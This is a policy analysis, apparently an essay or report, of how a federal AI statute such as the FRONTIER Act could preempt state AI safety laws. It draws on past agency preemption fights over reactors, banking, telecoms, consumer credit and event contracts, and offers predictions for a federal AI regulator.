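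Two days earlier Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had released a much longer draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. She also wanted to avoid a patchwork of state laws, but Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* noted that she and the White House differed on preemption and on companies' liability. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* described her draft as unlikely to advance in that form.

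### The FRONTIER Act's duties and its regulator

The most developed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July. It divides developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tier below.

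| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Developers that have started training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register and pay a fee; report risks from internal use, normally every three months |
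| Very large | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a federally licensed organisation to assess their safety measures at least every six months |

The bill is stricter on developers than California's SB 53. Their safety frameworks would have to meet federal minimum requirements, while California lets each company decide what to promise. "Loss of control" of a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face breach would probably have qualified.

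The licensed organisations would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that denied them access or ignored their reports could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation. But the bill sets no penalty for failing to meet the standard.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive the reports and license the assessors. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, and the bill specifies little else about the office. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for Commerce's existing AI testing centre and let it pay technical experts more than normal government salaries, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The July bill contains neither provision. It provides for fees from large developers, but only to cover the cost of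 registering them.

The Secretary of Commerce would personally hold the strongest power. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Developers could challenge a final order in the federal court in Washington, and anyone who wilfully violated an order could face ten years in prison.

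The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. That would replace some of the improvisation of June 2026 with written findings and court review. Officials might still avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for a restriction, such as foreign espionage.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't require federal approval before release. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed instead that developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

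### What the FRONTIER Act would take from states

Under Section 9(b), no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reports.

The bill doesn't define "new". If the word means "later than this Act", California can keep SB 53, but if it means "additional to the duties in this Act", California probably can't enforce that law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office supports the second reading, since it describes the clause as "aimed at" the California, New York and Illinois safety laws. The ban on enforcing state laws as well as adopting them also supports it. But the summary is not part of the statute, so a court could still choose the first reading.

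If the broader reading is right, states would lose their powers before the federal system was in place. Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would take effect as soon as the president signed the bill. Developers would then have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports.

A second gap is that section 9, read literally, protects AI developers of every size, while the federal duties apply only to those that pass 10^26 operations. This gap could grow as training gets more efficient, because the Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. Some dangerous models would then fall outside the federal rules, and states could not make their developers report incidents either.

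Yet the bill might leave states some stronger powers. California officials have recommended letting the state set baseline safety standards and order a dangerous model to be shut down. Section 9(b) doesn't clearly forbid either power, since neither is a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. A developer could still argue that they conflict with the federal scheme. If states kept these powers, the result would resemble nuclear regulation, where Minnesota could not tighten a reactor's limits but California could refuse new reactors.

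Section 9(c) is the savings clause. It preserves:

- general laws that do not target AI developers, which probably include ordinary injury law;
- state rules for the businesses and people who use AI, as long as they do not regulate how developers build or release models;
- laws that protect children from harm caused by AI;
- rules for a state government's own purchase and use of AI.

The bill also limits injury suits against licensed assessors. If a model caused a catastrophe, victims could sue an assessor only in federal court and only for wilful misconduct, not for carelessness. They would have to prove the misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". They could still sue the developer under state law.

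### From a moratorium to a federal floor

Congress first considered a far broader measure, a ten-year ban on state AI laws that House Republicans put into a budget bill in 2025. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Trahan (2026) recalled in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that the White House then tried to add the ban to a defence bill.

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined federal safety duties with a three-year ban on state regulation of how developers build AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). OpenAI had just published a plan for what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into federal ones (Khan 2026).

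Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat undercut the draft within days. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft and replaced the three-year ban with the narrower section 9. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, then called the July version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", although he still saw flaws. Trahan's office said the consumer group Public Knowledge had also decided to support it.

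On 19 November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed floor preemption instead, which would let states go further than the federal duties. In a 1 December essay, she said she was also revising the bill to cover near misses, give independent evaluators "embedded access" to the largest developers, and let the government order specific fixes. The new wording on state laws doesn't appear to have been included in a formal bill. H.R. 9925 will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless it passes first, so its sponsors will probably have to introduce a new bill.

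### One national standard or a federal minimum?

In November 2025, President Trump said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" rather than "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The FRONTIER Act's sponsors used similar language when they introduced it. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised "uniform transparency, and safety standards, instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). Trahan, who introduced the bill with Obernolte, promised developers "a single, clear national standard to build on".

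Supporters of a floor think a single standard could leave the public less protected. Sacha Haworth, a critic of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". By December Trahan was crediting state laws with giving Congress "a blueprint for how to build the public trust". She also argued that the United States had kept its lead in AI despite California's law, since many of the top companies are still in California. This is weak evidence, as is EPIC's similar argument, because a developer that left California would probably still have to follow the state's rules.

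The case for uniformity is weaker for incident reports than for rules about how developers train models. Sending the same facts to two governments takes relatively little extra work, and a state that receives them directly doesn't have to rely on a federal official to act.

### One state law under four clauses

Suppose a state requires developers to report within 24 hours of discovering that one of their models has escaped a test environment, even if nobody is hurt, and a federal law requires a report within 72 hours. If a developer discovers an escape at 9 a.m. on Monday, the state report is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the federal report by 9 a.m. on Thursday.

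| Federal clause | Reports the developer owes | Who decides whether the state law survives | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year moratorium on state rules for AI development | Thursday's only | A judge | The state or the developer |
| Ceiling | Thursday's only | A judge | The state or the developer |
| Floor | Both | A judge, unless Congress gives the question to the agency | The state or the developer |
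| Agency chooses which state laws survive | Depends on the agency | The agency | The losing side sues the agency, and either party can appeal the judge's ruling |

Under the moratorium, the judge must decide whether a state's incident-reporting rule regulates "development". If it does, the state cannot enforce it for three years, even if Congress has provided no federal reporting system. The rule takes effect again when the moratorium ends, unless the state has repealed it or Congress has extended the moratorium.

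A ceiling has no end date, but it displaces only state rules on the subjects it covers, so the state would argue that its rule concerns something else, such as public emergencies. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act works like a ceiling if the word "new" there means "additional".

The floor could be hard to apply even though a 24-hour deadline is shorter than a 72-hour one. The developer might argue that a rushed report is less protective because it takes engineers away from containing the model. Or the state law might have a shorter deadline but cover fewer kinds of incident. The judge would then have to choose between comparing the two laws as a whole and comparing them provision by provision.

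Under the last clause, the state has a much harder case. If the agency rejects the 24-hour rule, the state must persuade a judge that the agency misread its powers, skipped a required procedure or acted unreasonably, and not just that the state's rule is better. If the agency approves the rule, the developer faces the same difficulty. A new president's appointees could also reverse the decision, although they would have to explain why.

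In the first three cases the federal government could also appeal if it had become a party.

### Wording that would decide later lawsuits

Congress could make it easier or harder for a future AI regulator to take states to court through five drafting choices.

- An exclusive jurisdiction clause would give the regulator a ready argument against any state law that touched AI developers. The CFTC has used such a clause to reach football contracts that nobody discussed in 1974. The FRONTIER Act does not give the Under Secretary exclusive jurisdiction over developers.
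- Congress can tell judges how much deference to give the regulator on preemption, as it did for the Comptroller in the Dodd-Frank Act. The limit would have to cover definitions too. A regulator that could define "incident" or "developer" might displace a state law without ever issuing a formal preemption decision.
- A floor needs someone to judge which law is "more protective". If the regulator makes that decision, it can turn a floor into a ceiling by finding that stricter state laws protect nobody. If judges make it, the regulator has to persuade them.
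- The regulator could have its own power to litigate, as the CFTC and the Comptroller do. The FRONTIER Act leaves lawsuits to the Attorney General, so the Under Secretary would need the Justice Department's agreement to sue a state. The Atomic Energy Commission could not get that agreement in 1969, but the Justice Department of 2026 has been eager to challenge state AI laws.
- State officials could enforce the federal duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state attorney general who opts in would receive developers' incident reports and could sue them for violations. But a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put the state's case on hold, and the state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision. A lenient federal settlement might therefore end a state's stronger case without anyone having to argue preemption.

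## Why agencies challenge states, and what each explanation predicts for AI

The wording of a statute passed by Congress would affect how easily a federal AI authority could take states to court, but not how willing it would be to do so. The earlier episodes offer evidence on both ease and willingness.

| Episode | Who asked for it? | What had Congress written? | Did a federal rule replace the state's? | What did the courts decide? |
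|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC and Minnesota's reactor limits, 1969–72 | The agency, more than the utility | Federal control of reactors, by implication | Yes, a looser one | For the federal side |
| OCC and state lending laws, 2003–09 | Banks | Federal conditions on national banks' mortgages; visitorial powers | Partly | For the OCC on subsidiaries, for states on lawsuits |
| OCC, escrow interest and card fees, 2024–26 | Banks, later with White House encouragement | Dodd-Frank's limits on preemption | No | Divided; appeals pending |
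| FCC and Minnesota's rules for Vonage, 2003–07 | Vonage | Federal power over interstate calls, state power over local ones | Partly, for 911 calls | For the FCC |
| FCC and city broadband, 2015–16 | Two city networks | A general duty to encourage broadband | No | For the states |
| FCC and small cells, 2018–20 | Wireless companies | An express clause | Yes | Mostly for the FCC |
| FCC and net neutrality, 2018–22 | The FCC's new majority | Little power over "information services" | No | For the states |
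| FCC and California's landlines, 2026 | AT&T | A federal certificate for ending service | Partly | Pending |
| CFTC and event contracts, 2026 | Unclear | Exclusive jurisdiction and a savings clause | Not yet | Divided |
| Campaign against state AI laws, 2025–26 | The White House | No AI statute | No | No ruling against a state law |

Firms asked for federal help in half of these episodes, but the results in court depended more on what Congress had written than on whether firms had asked. The FCC won when it could cite an express clause or its power over interstate calls. It lost when it relied on a general duty to encourage broadband, and again after it had given up the power it needed.

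All ten episodes involve federal officials who attacked state law, so they cannot show how often this happens. *A Presumption Against Agency Preemption* (Mendelson 2008) gives a rough idea. Mendelson searched 485 proposed and final rulemaking documents from May 2006 and found only six that would displace state laws. Her count covers one month and leaves out less visible methods, such as letters. In August 2005, for example, while California's attorney general was suing tuna companies to get mercury warnings on their cans, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him that federal law barred the warnings. It copied the letter to the judge, who dismissed the suit.

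### An agency that invited stricter state laws, then changed its mind

Some agencies have encouraged states to go further. In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told states that they could enforce a wide range of federal consumer finance laws, even against a company the bureau was already suing. The bureau's director, Rohit Chopra, described the aim in the announcement as "promoting state enforcement, not suffocating it".

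The Fair Credit Reporting Act bars state requirements on "any subject matter regulated under" certain of its sections. One of those sections covers a few matters about the contents of a credit report, such as how old a debt can be. In July 2022 the CFPB reasoned that this section does not regulate medical debt in general, so a state could ban all medical debts from credit reports. In October 2025 it reversed its position, reasoning that the section's subject is all information in credit reports and that the Act therefore overrides such a ban.

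The earlier reading had mattered to states. After the bureau issued it, at least five, including California and New York, banned medical debt from credit reports, according to CFPB's *Strengthening State-Level Consumer Protections* (2025). That report, published in the last days of the Biden administration, urged states to pass stronger laws because federal law should be "a floor, not a ceiling".

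That May, the bureau withdrew its reading of the credit-reporting clause. It also narrowed its view of state enforcement. According to Cooley's *Trump CFPB Asserts Narrower Role for State Enforcement of Federal Consumer Law* (2025), the bureau held that states could still sue under its founding statute, but not under other federal laws such as the Truth in Lending Act.

CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting Act Preemption of State Laws* (2025), the October rule, first argues that the bureau should never have interpreted the clause, because an agency's view on preemption carries no special weight unless Congress has given it that role. It then interprets the clause anyway, reaching the opposite conclusion from the bureau's earlier interpretation.

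The new leadership still accepted a role for states in consumer finance. In an April 2025 memo, the bureau promised to shift resources away from enforcement and supervision that states could do, which the law firm Sidley's *Consumer Financial Protection in Texas Navigating State and Federal Enforcement* (2025) called a "sharp pivot toward federalism". If the aim was less regulation overall, it was consistent to let states take over enforcement that the bureau was giving up but not let them add stricter rules on credit reports.

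### Preemption claims in the introductions to rules

In 2006, the FDA claimed in a rule's introduction that its approval of drug labels preempted state law, a claim that failed in *Wyeth v. Levine*. It argued that its approval set a maximum as well as a minimum for warnings, because too many could scare patients away from useful drugs. Other agencies also announced preemption in rule introductions. The Transportation Department had made a similar argument in 2005, warning that stricter state requirements for car roofs, including those imposed through injury suits, would upset its balance between stronger roofs and other goals.

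In May 2009, President Obama's *Memorandum on Preemption* told agencies not to claim preemption in a rule's introduction unless the rule itself also provided for it, and to include preemption in a rule only where the law justified it. It also told them to review such claims from the previous ten years. Nobody could enforce the memorandum in court. Gilman's *Presidents, Preemption, and the States* reported early signs that agencies were responding, but the OCC kept its lists of displaced state laws in 2011.

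### When the agency is following the statute

The simplest explanation is that Congress wanted the agency to challenge the state. An agency that is only carrying out its statute should keep the same position when the presidency changes hands, whichever firms benefit. The AEC fits fairly well, since its lawyers told Congress in 1959 much the same thing they told Minnesota ten years later. The CFPB doesn't fit, because it has read the credit-reporting clause in two incompatible ways, though one of those readings may be correct.

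Mendelson worried less about agencies that interpret an express preemption clause, because Congress has made at least some decision about state law. She worried more about statutes that don't mention preemption, and proposed that courts presume an agency has no power to preempt under them unless Congress clearly delegated it.

An agency's success in court used to be weak evidence that it had read the statute faithfully. Sharkey (2008), in *A Model for Products Liability Preemption*, observed that the Supreme Court tended to follow the agency's view of whether federal law preempted injury suits, both when the agency favored preemption and when it opposed it. The Court broke that pattern a year later in *Wyeth*, and an agency's victory should be better evidence now that *Loper Bright* has reduced deference.

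Other scholars also wanted judges to examine these claims more closely. Thomas Merrill argued in 2008 that courts should make the final decision on preemption, with agencies advising on how state rules affect federal programmes. Buzbee (2012) called for "preemption hard look review", in which judges would test the facts and policy reasons behind an agency's claim. In *Administrative Law as the New Federalism*, Metzger saw signs that the Supreme Court was beginning to connect ordinary administrative law with the protection of states. Metzger's later *Federalism and Federal Agency Reform* (2011) considered whether the Court was giving states a special role in monitoring federal agencies, and concluded that the Court had not justified one.

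### When firms want relief from state law

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a pattern now called capture. A captured agency should act when firms complain, stop when they are satisfied, and see little need to replace the state's rule. The OCC acted at National City's request in 2003, and its 2026 escrow rule left each bank free to pay no interest. In a law review note, Roscoe defended the system of parallel state and federal bank regulators partly by citing the danger of capture.

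The AEC is the clearest counterexample to capture, because it objected when the utility tried to settle with Minnesota. The FCC also sided with two city networks in 2015, against the interests of large telephone and cable companies. A firm's request for help is therefore a poor test of capture. A better test is how the agency responds when the firm and the state reach a deal.

Capture is a plausible risk for an AI authority because a few large companies dominate the industry, and small groups can lobby together more easily. But those companies differ on state regulation. xAI has sued two states over their AI laws, while OpenAI asked California for stronger rules in 2026. A large developer might welcome a strict state law if its smaller rivals could not afford to comply.

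### Fees, and firms that can choose another regulator

The economist William Niskanen proposed in 1971 that officials try to enlarge their budgets. Armstrong's *Chevron Deference and Agency Self-Interest* examines how courts should treat an agency whose reading of the law serves its own financial interest. The OCC is the obvious example, since it funded itself with fees from banks that could switch to a state regulator.

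The CFTC's position is partly similar, because a betting company can run a sportsbook under state licences or open an exchange under federal law, and DraftKings and FanDuel have done both. But the CFTC gets its budget from Congress, so it does not lose income when a company chooses the states. The AEC also depended on Congress for money, and the CFPB draws its funds from the Federal Reserve, so this explanation accounts for little outside banking.

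This explanation would probably explain little in AI either. Developers could not escape a compulsory federal authority by choosing a state one, so the authority would have no reason to compete for them. That would change if Congress made federal registration optional and exempted registered developers from state rules.

### When an agency defends its own decisions

In 1989 the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that agencies often care more about control over their own work than about money. Mendelson applied a related idea to preemption, arguing that an agency has a stake in proving its own policy right and usually has no experts on the value of leaving decisions to states. In theory, presidents have required agencies to consider the effect of their rules on states since 1987. But Mendelson cites a Government Accountability Office audit that found only five such assessments among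 11,000 final rules issued between 1996 and 1998.

She also showed how such an agency could displace almost any stricter state rule. Most safety statutes have a main goal, such as protecting consumers, and other goals that moderate it, such as keeping costs down. Suppose the federal consumer safety agency recalls garden hoses that release more than 15 parts per billion of lead into the water, and a state requires warning labels on hoses that release more than 5. The state's rule serves the main goal, but the agency can argue that it upsets the balance between safety and manufacturers' freedom. If courts keep accepting that argument, the agency can take over the whole field one rule at a time.

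The Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). The Transportation Department had let carmakers choose among safety devices while phasing them in. It persuaded the justices that a suit over a missing airbag would interfere with that choice, even though the statute expressly preserved injury claims.

An agency's wish to defend its own decisions explains the AEC's behavior better than any other motive, but it doesn't explain why other agencies have given up authority. The CFPB invited states into its field in 2022, the FCC gave up most of its power over broadband in 2018, and the CFTC tried to keep sports and political contracts off its exchanges in 2024.

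An AI authority could easily make Mendelson's garden-hose argument against any state whose deadline for incident reports was shorter than the federal one.

### When the president directs the agency

In an influential 2001 article, Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, described how recent presidents had come to direct the work of federal agencies. Gilman applied this to preemption and concluded that presidents from Reagan to Obama had praised the states' role when it suited their policies and otherwise disregarded it. Reagan's 1987 order forbade agencies to displace state law unless Congress clearly intended it. In 1998 Clinton replaced it with an order listing nine circumstances in which agencies could override states, then suspended the new order after governors and members of Congress protested.

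There is also direct evidence of White House involvement. According to Gilman, emails obtained by a trade association of plaintiffs' lawyers showed that the White House budget office had drafted the preemption language in a 2007 federal rule on car door locks. The association had an interest in the dispute, since preemption would have left its members with fewer cases, but its evidence was the government's own emails.

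Presidents can also use state law to achieve what their agencies cannot. *Administrative States* describes leaving state laws in place as one of several ways a president can pursue a policy that federal agencies lack the authority to adopt. State policies may also outlast the president's time in office. This explanation fits the Biden administration's support for state bans on medical debt in credit reports.

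Presidential direction explains the timing of many recent reversals. The FCC, the CFTC and the CFPB changed their positions on state law after a new president took office, and the Justice Department dropped its net neutrality case against California soon after Biden's inauguration. But *Inside agency preemption* (Sharkey 2012) found that the growing role of agencies in preemption disputes had continued "unchecked by the change in presidential administrations". The OCC similarly defended preemption under Bush, Obama, Biden and Trump. In 1969 the White House even stopped the Justice Department from joining the AEC's dispute with Minnesota.

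For AI, the president's wishes probably matter most at present. No agency has a settled reading of an AI statute or years of its own decisions on AI to defend, and the campaign against state AI laws began with an executive order.

### Predictions for a federal AI authority

These predictions depend on choices Congress has not yet made. The time limits are somewhat arbitrary, but without them it would be hard to show that a prediction had failed.

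| If Congress... | Prediction | The prediction fails if... |
|---|---|---|
| funds the authority through compulsory fees | Its leaders will not advertise freedom from state law to attract developers | They do so within five years |
| funds it through fees, makes registration optional and exempts registered developers from state rules | Its leaders will publicly promote the exemption within three years | They do not |
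| has it regulate only a few large developers | It will first challenge a state law that at least one of them has publicly opposed | None of them had opposed the law |
| gives it a duty to promote the AI industry | Its first case against a stricter state rule will include the argument that the rule harms innovation | It relies only on safety or the wording of the statute |
| lets the president dismiss its head | It will reverse its position on at least one state law within two years of a change of party in the White House | It keeps all its positions |
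| sets a ceiling on safety rules | Federal officials will act against California, New York or Illinois within two years if the state keeps enforcing a stricter rule | They leave all such rules alone |
| sets a floor | They will not challenge a state's reporting deadline just for being shorter during the first five years | They bring such a challenge |

The prediction about presidential control has the most evidence, because several agencies have already reversed themselves in this way. It would apply to the FRONTIER Act's regulator, which would be inside the Commerce Department. A commission with members from both parties might change more slowly, but the CFTC shows that empty seats can leave one appointee in charge.

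The prediction about promoting the industry is based largely on the AEC. Removing an agency's duty to promote the industry might also achieve less than it seems to, because Mendelson's argument applies to any statute that tells an agency to weigh safety against costs. Congress would have to state separately that meeting the federal standard does not make a stricter state rule an obstacle.

Better procedure could help a little. Sharkey (2012), in *Inside Agency Preemption*, proposed that each agency make someone on its staff responsible for states' interests and check the facts behind its preemption claims, with outside oversight. She also suggested a way to notify attorneys general when an agency plans to preempt state law. Early notice from an AI authority would give states time to send evidence from their own incident reports.

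### National security and conflicts with developers

An AI authority would have a stronger security argument than the bank or telephone regulators had. Advanced models can help attackers break into computer networks, and details of how to steal or misuse a model should not be public. If a state demanded such details, federal officials would have a good reason to object.

But a security argument does not always persuade Congress. In December 2006 the Department of Homeland Security claimed the power to displace state rules on protecting chemical plants from terrorists. The law that let it regulate the plants did not mention state law. New Jersey, which had seven high-risk plants, required many operators to consider safer technology, and the department wanted to give companies more flexibility. It softened its position after New Jersey's members of Congress protested. At the end of 2007 Congress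 added a savings clause that let states set stricter rules unless they actually conflicted with the federal ones.

The federal government is also a major customer for AI, and it can have disputes with its suppliers. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

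The same administration supported xAI against two states while fighting Anthropic, which makes simple regulatory capture a less convincing explanation. An AI authority under close presidential control might help some developers against states and leave others to defend themselves. The evidence for this is still limited, since xAI was the company that sued. Conflicts between the federal government and a company may also be temporary, as the CFTC's reversal over Kalshi shows.

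### Which state AI rules are most exposed

Without a federal AI statute, state laws that affect a model's answers are the most exposed to federal challenge. These include the anti-discrimination duties that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have already attacked. Laws on incident reports and published safety frameworks are less exposed for now.

A ceiling like the one in the FRONTIER Act would change this order. Incident reports, disclosures and audits would become the easiest targets because the bill names them. State experiments with rules that produce safety information would be at risk, even though such rules interfere little with how developers build models. The bill's wording might still allow a state to shut down a dangerous model, but developers and federal officials would have strong practical reasons to challenge that power.

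The state rules least exposed to federal challenge include those for the state's own purchases of AI and those for hospitals, employers and other businesses that use it. States also have a good claim to decide whether a data centre can have the land, water and electricity it needs. Their reasons would matter, because the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new nuclear plants as an economic measure and warned that one based on safety would be preempted.

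Injury suits under state law are fairly safe too, but *Monsanto* suggests an exception. If Congress let an AI authority approve a developer's safety warnings and barred states from requiring different ones, the developer could argue that federal law preempted a suit over a missing warning. A suit over careless testing would be harder to block.
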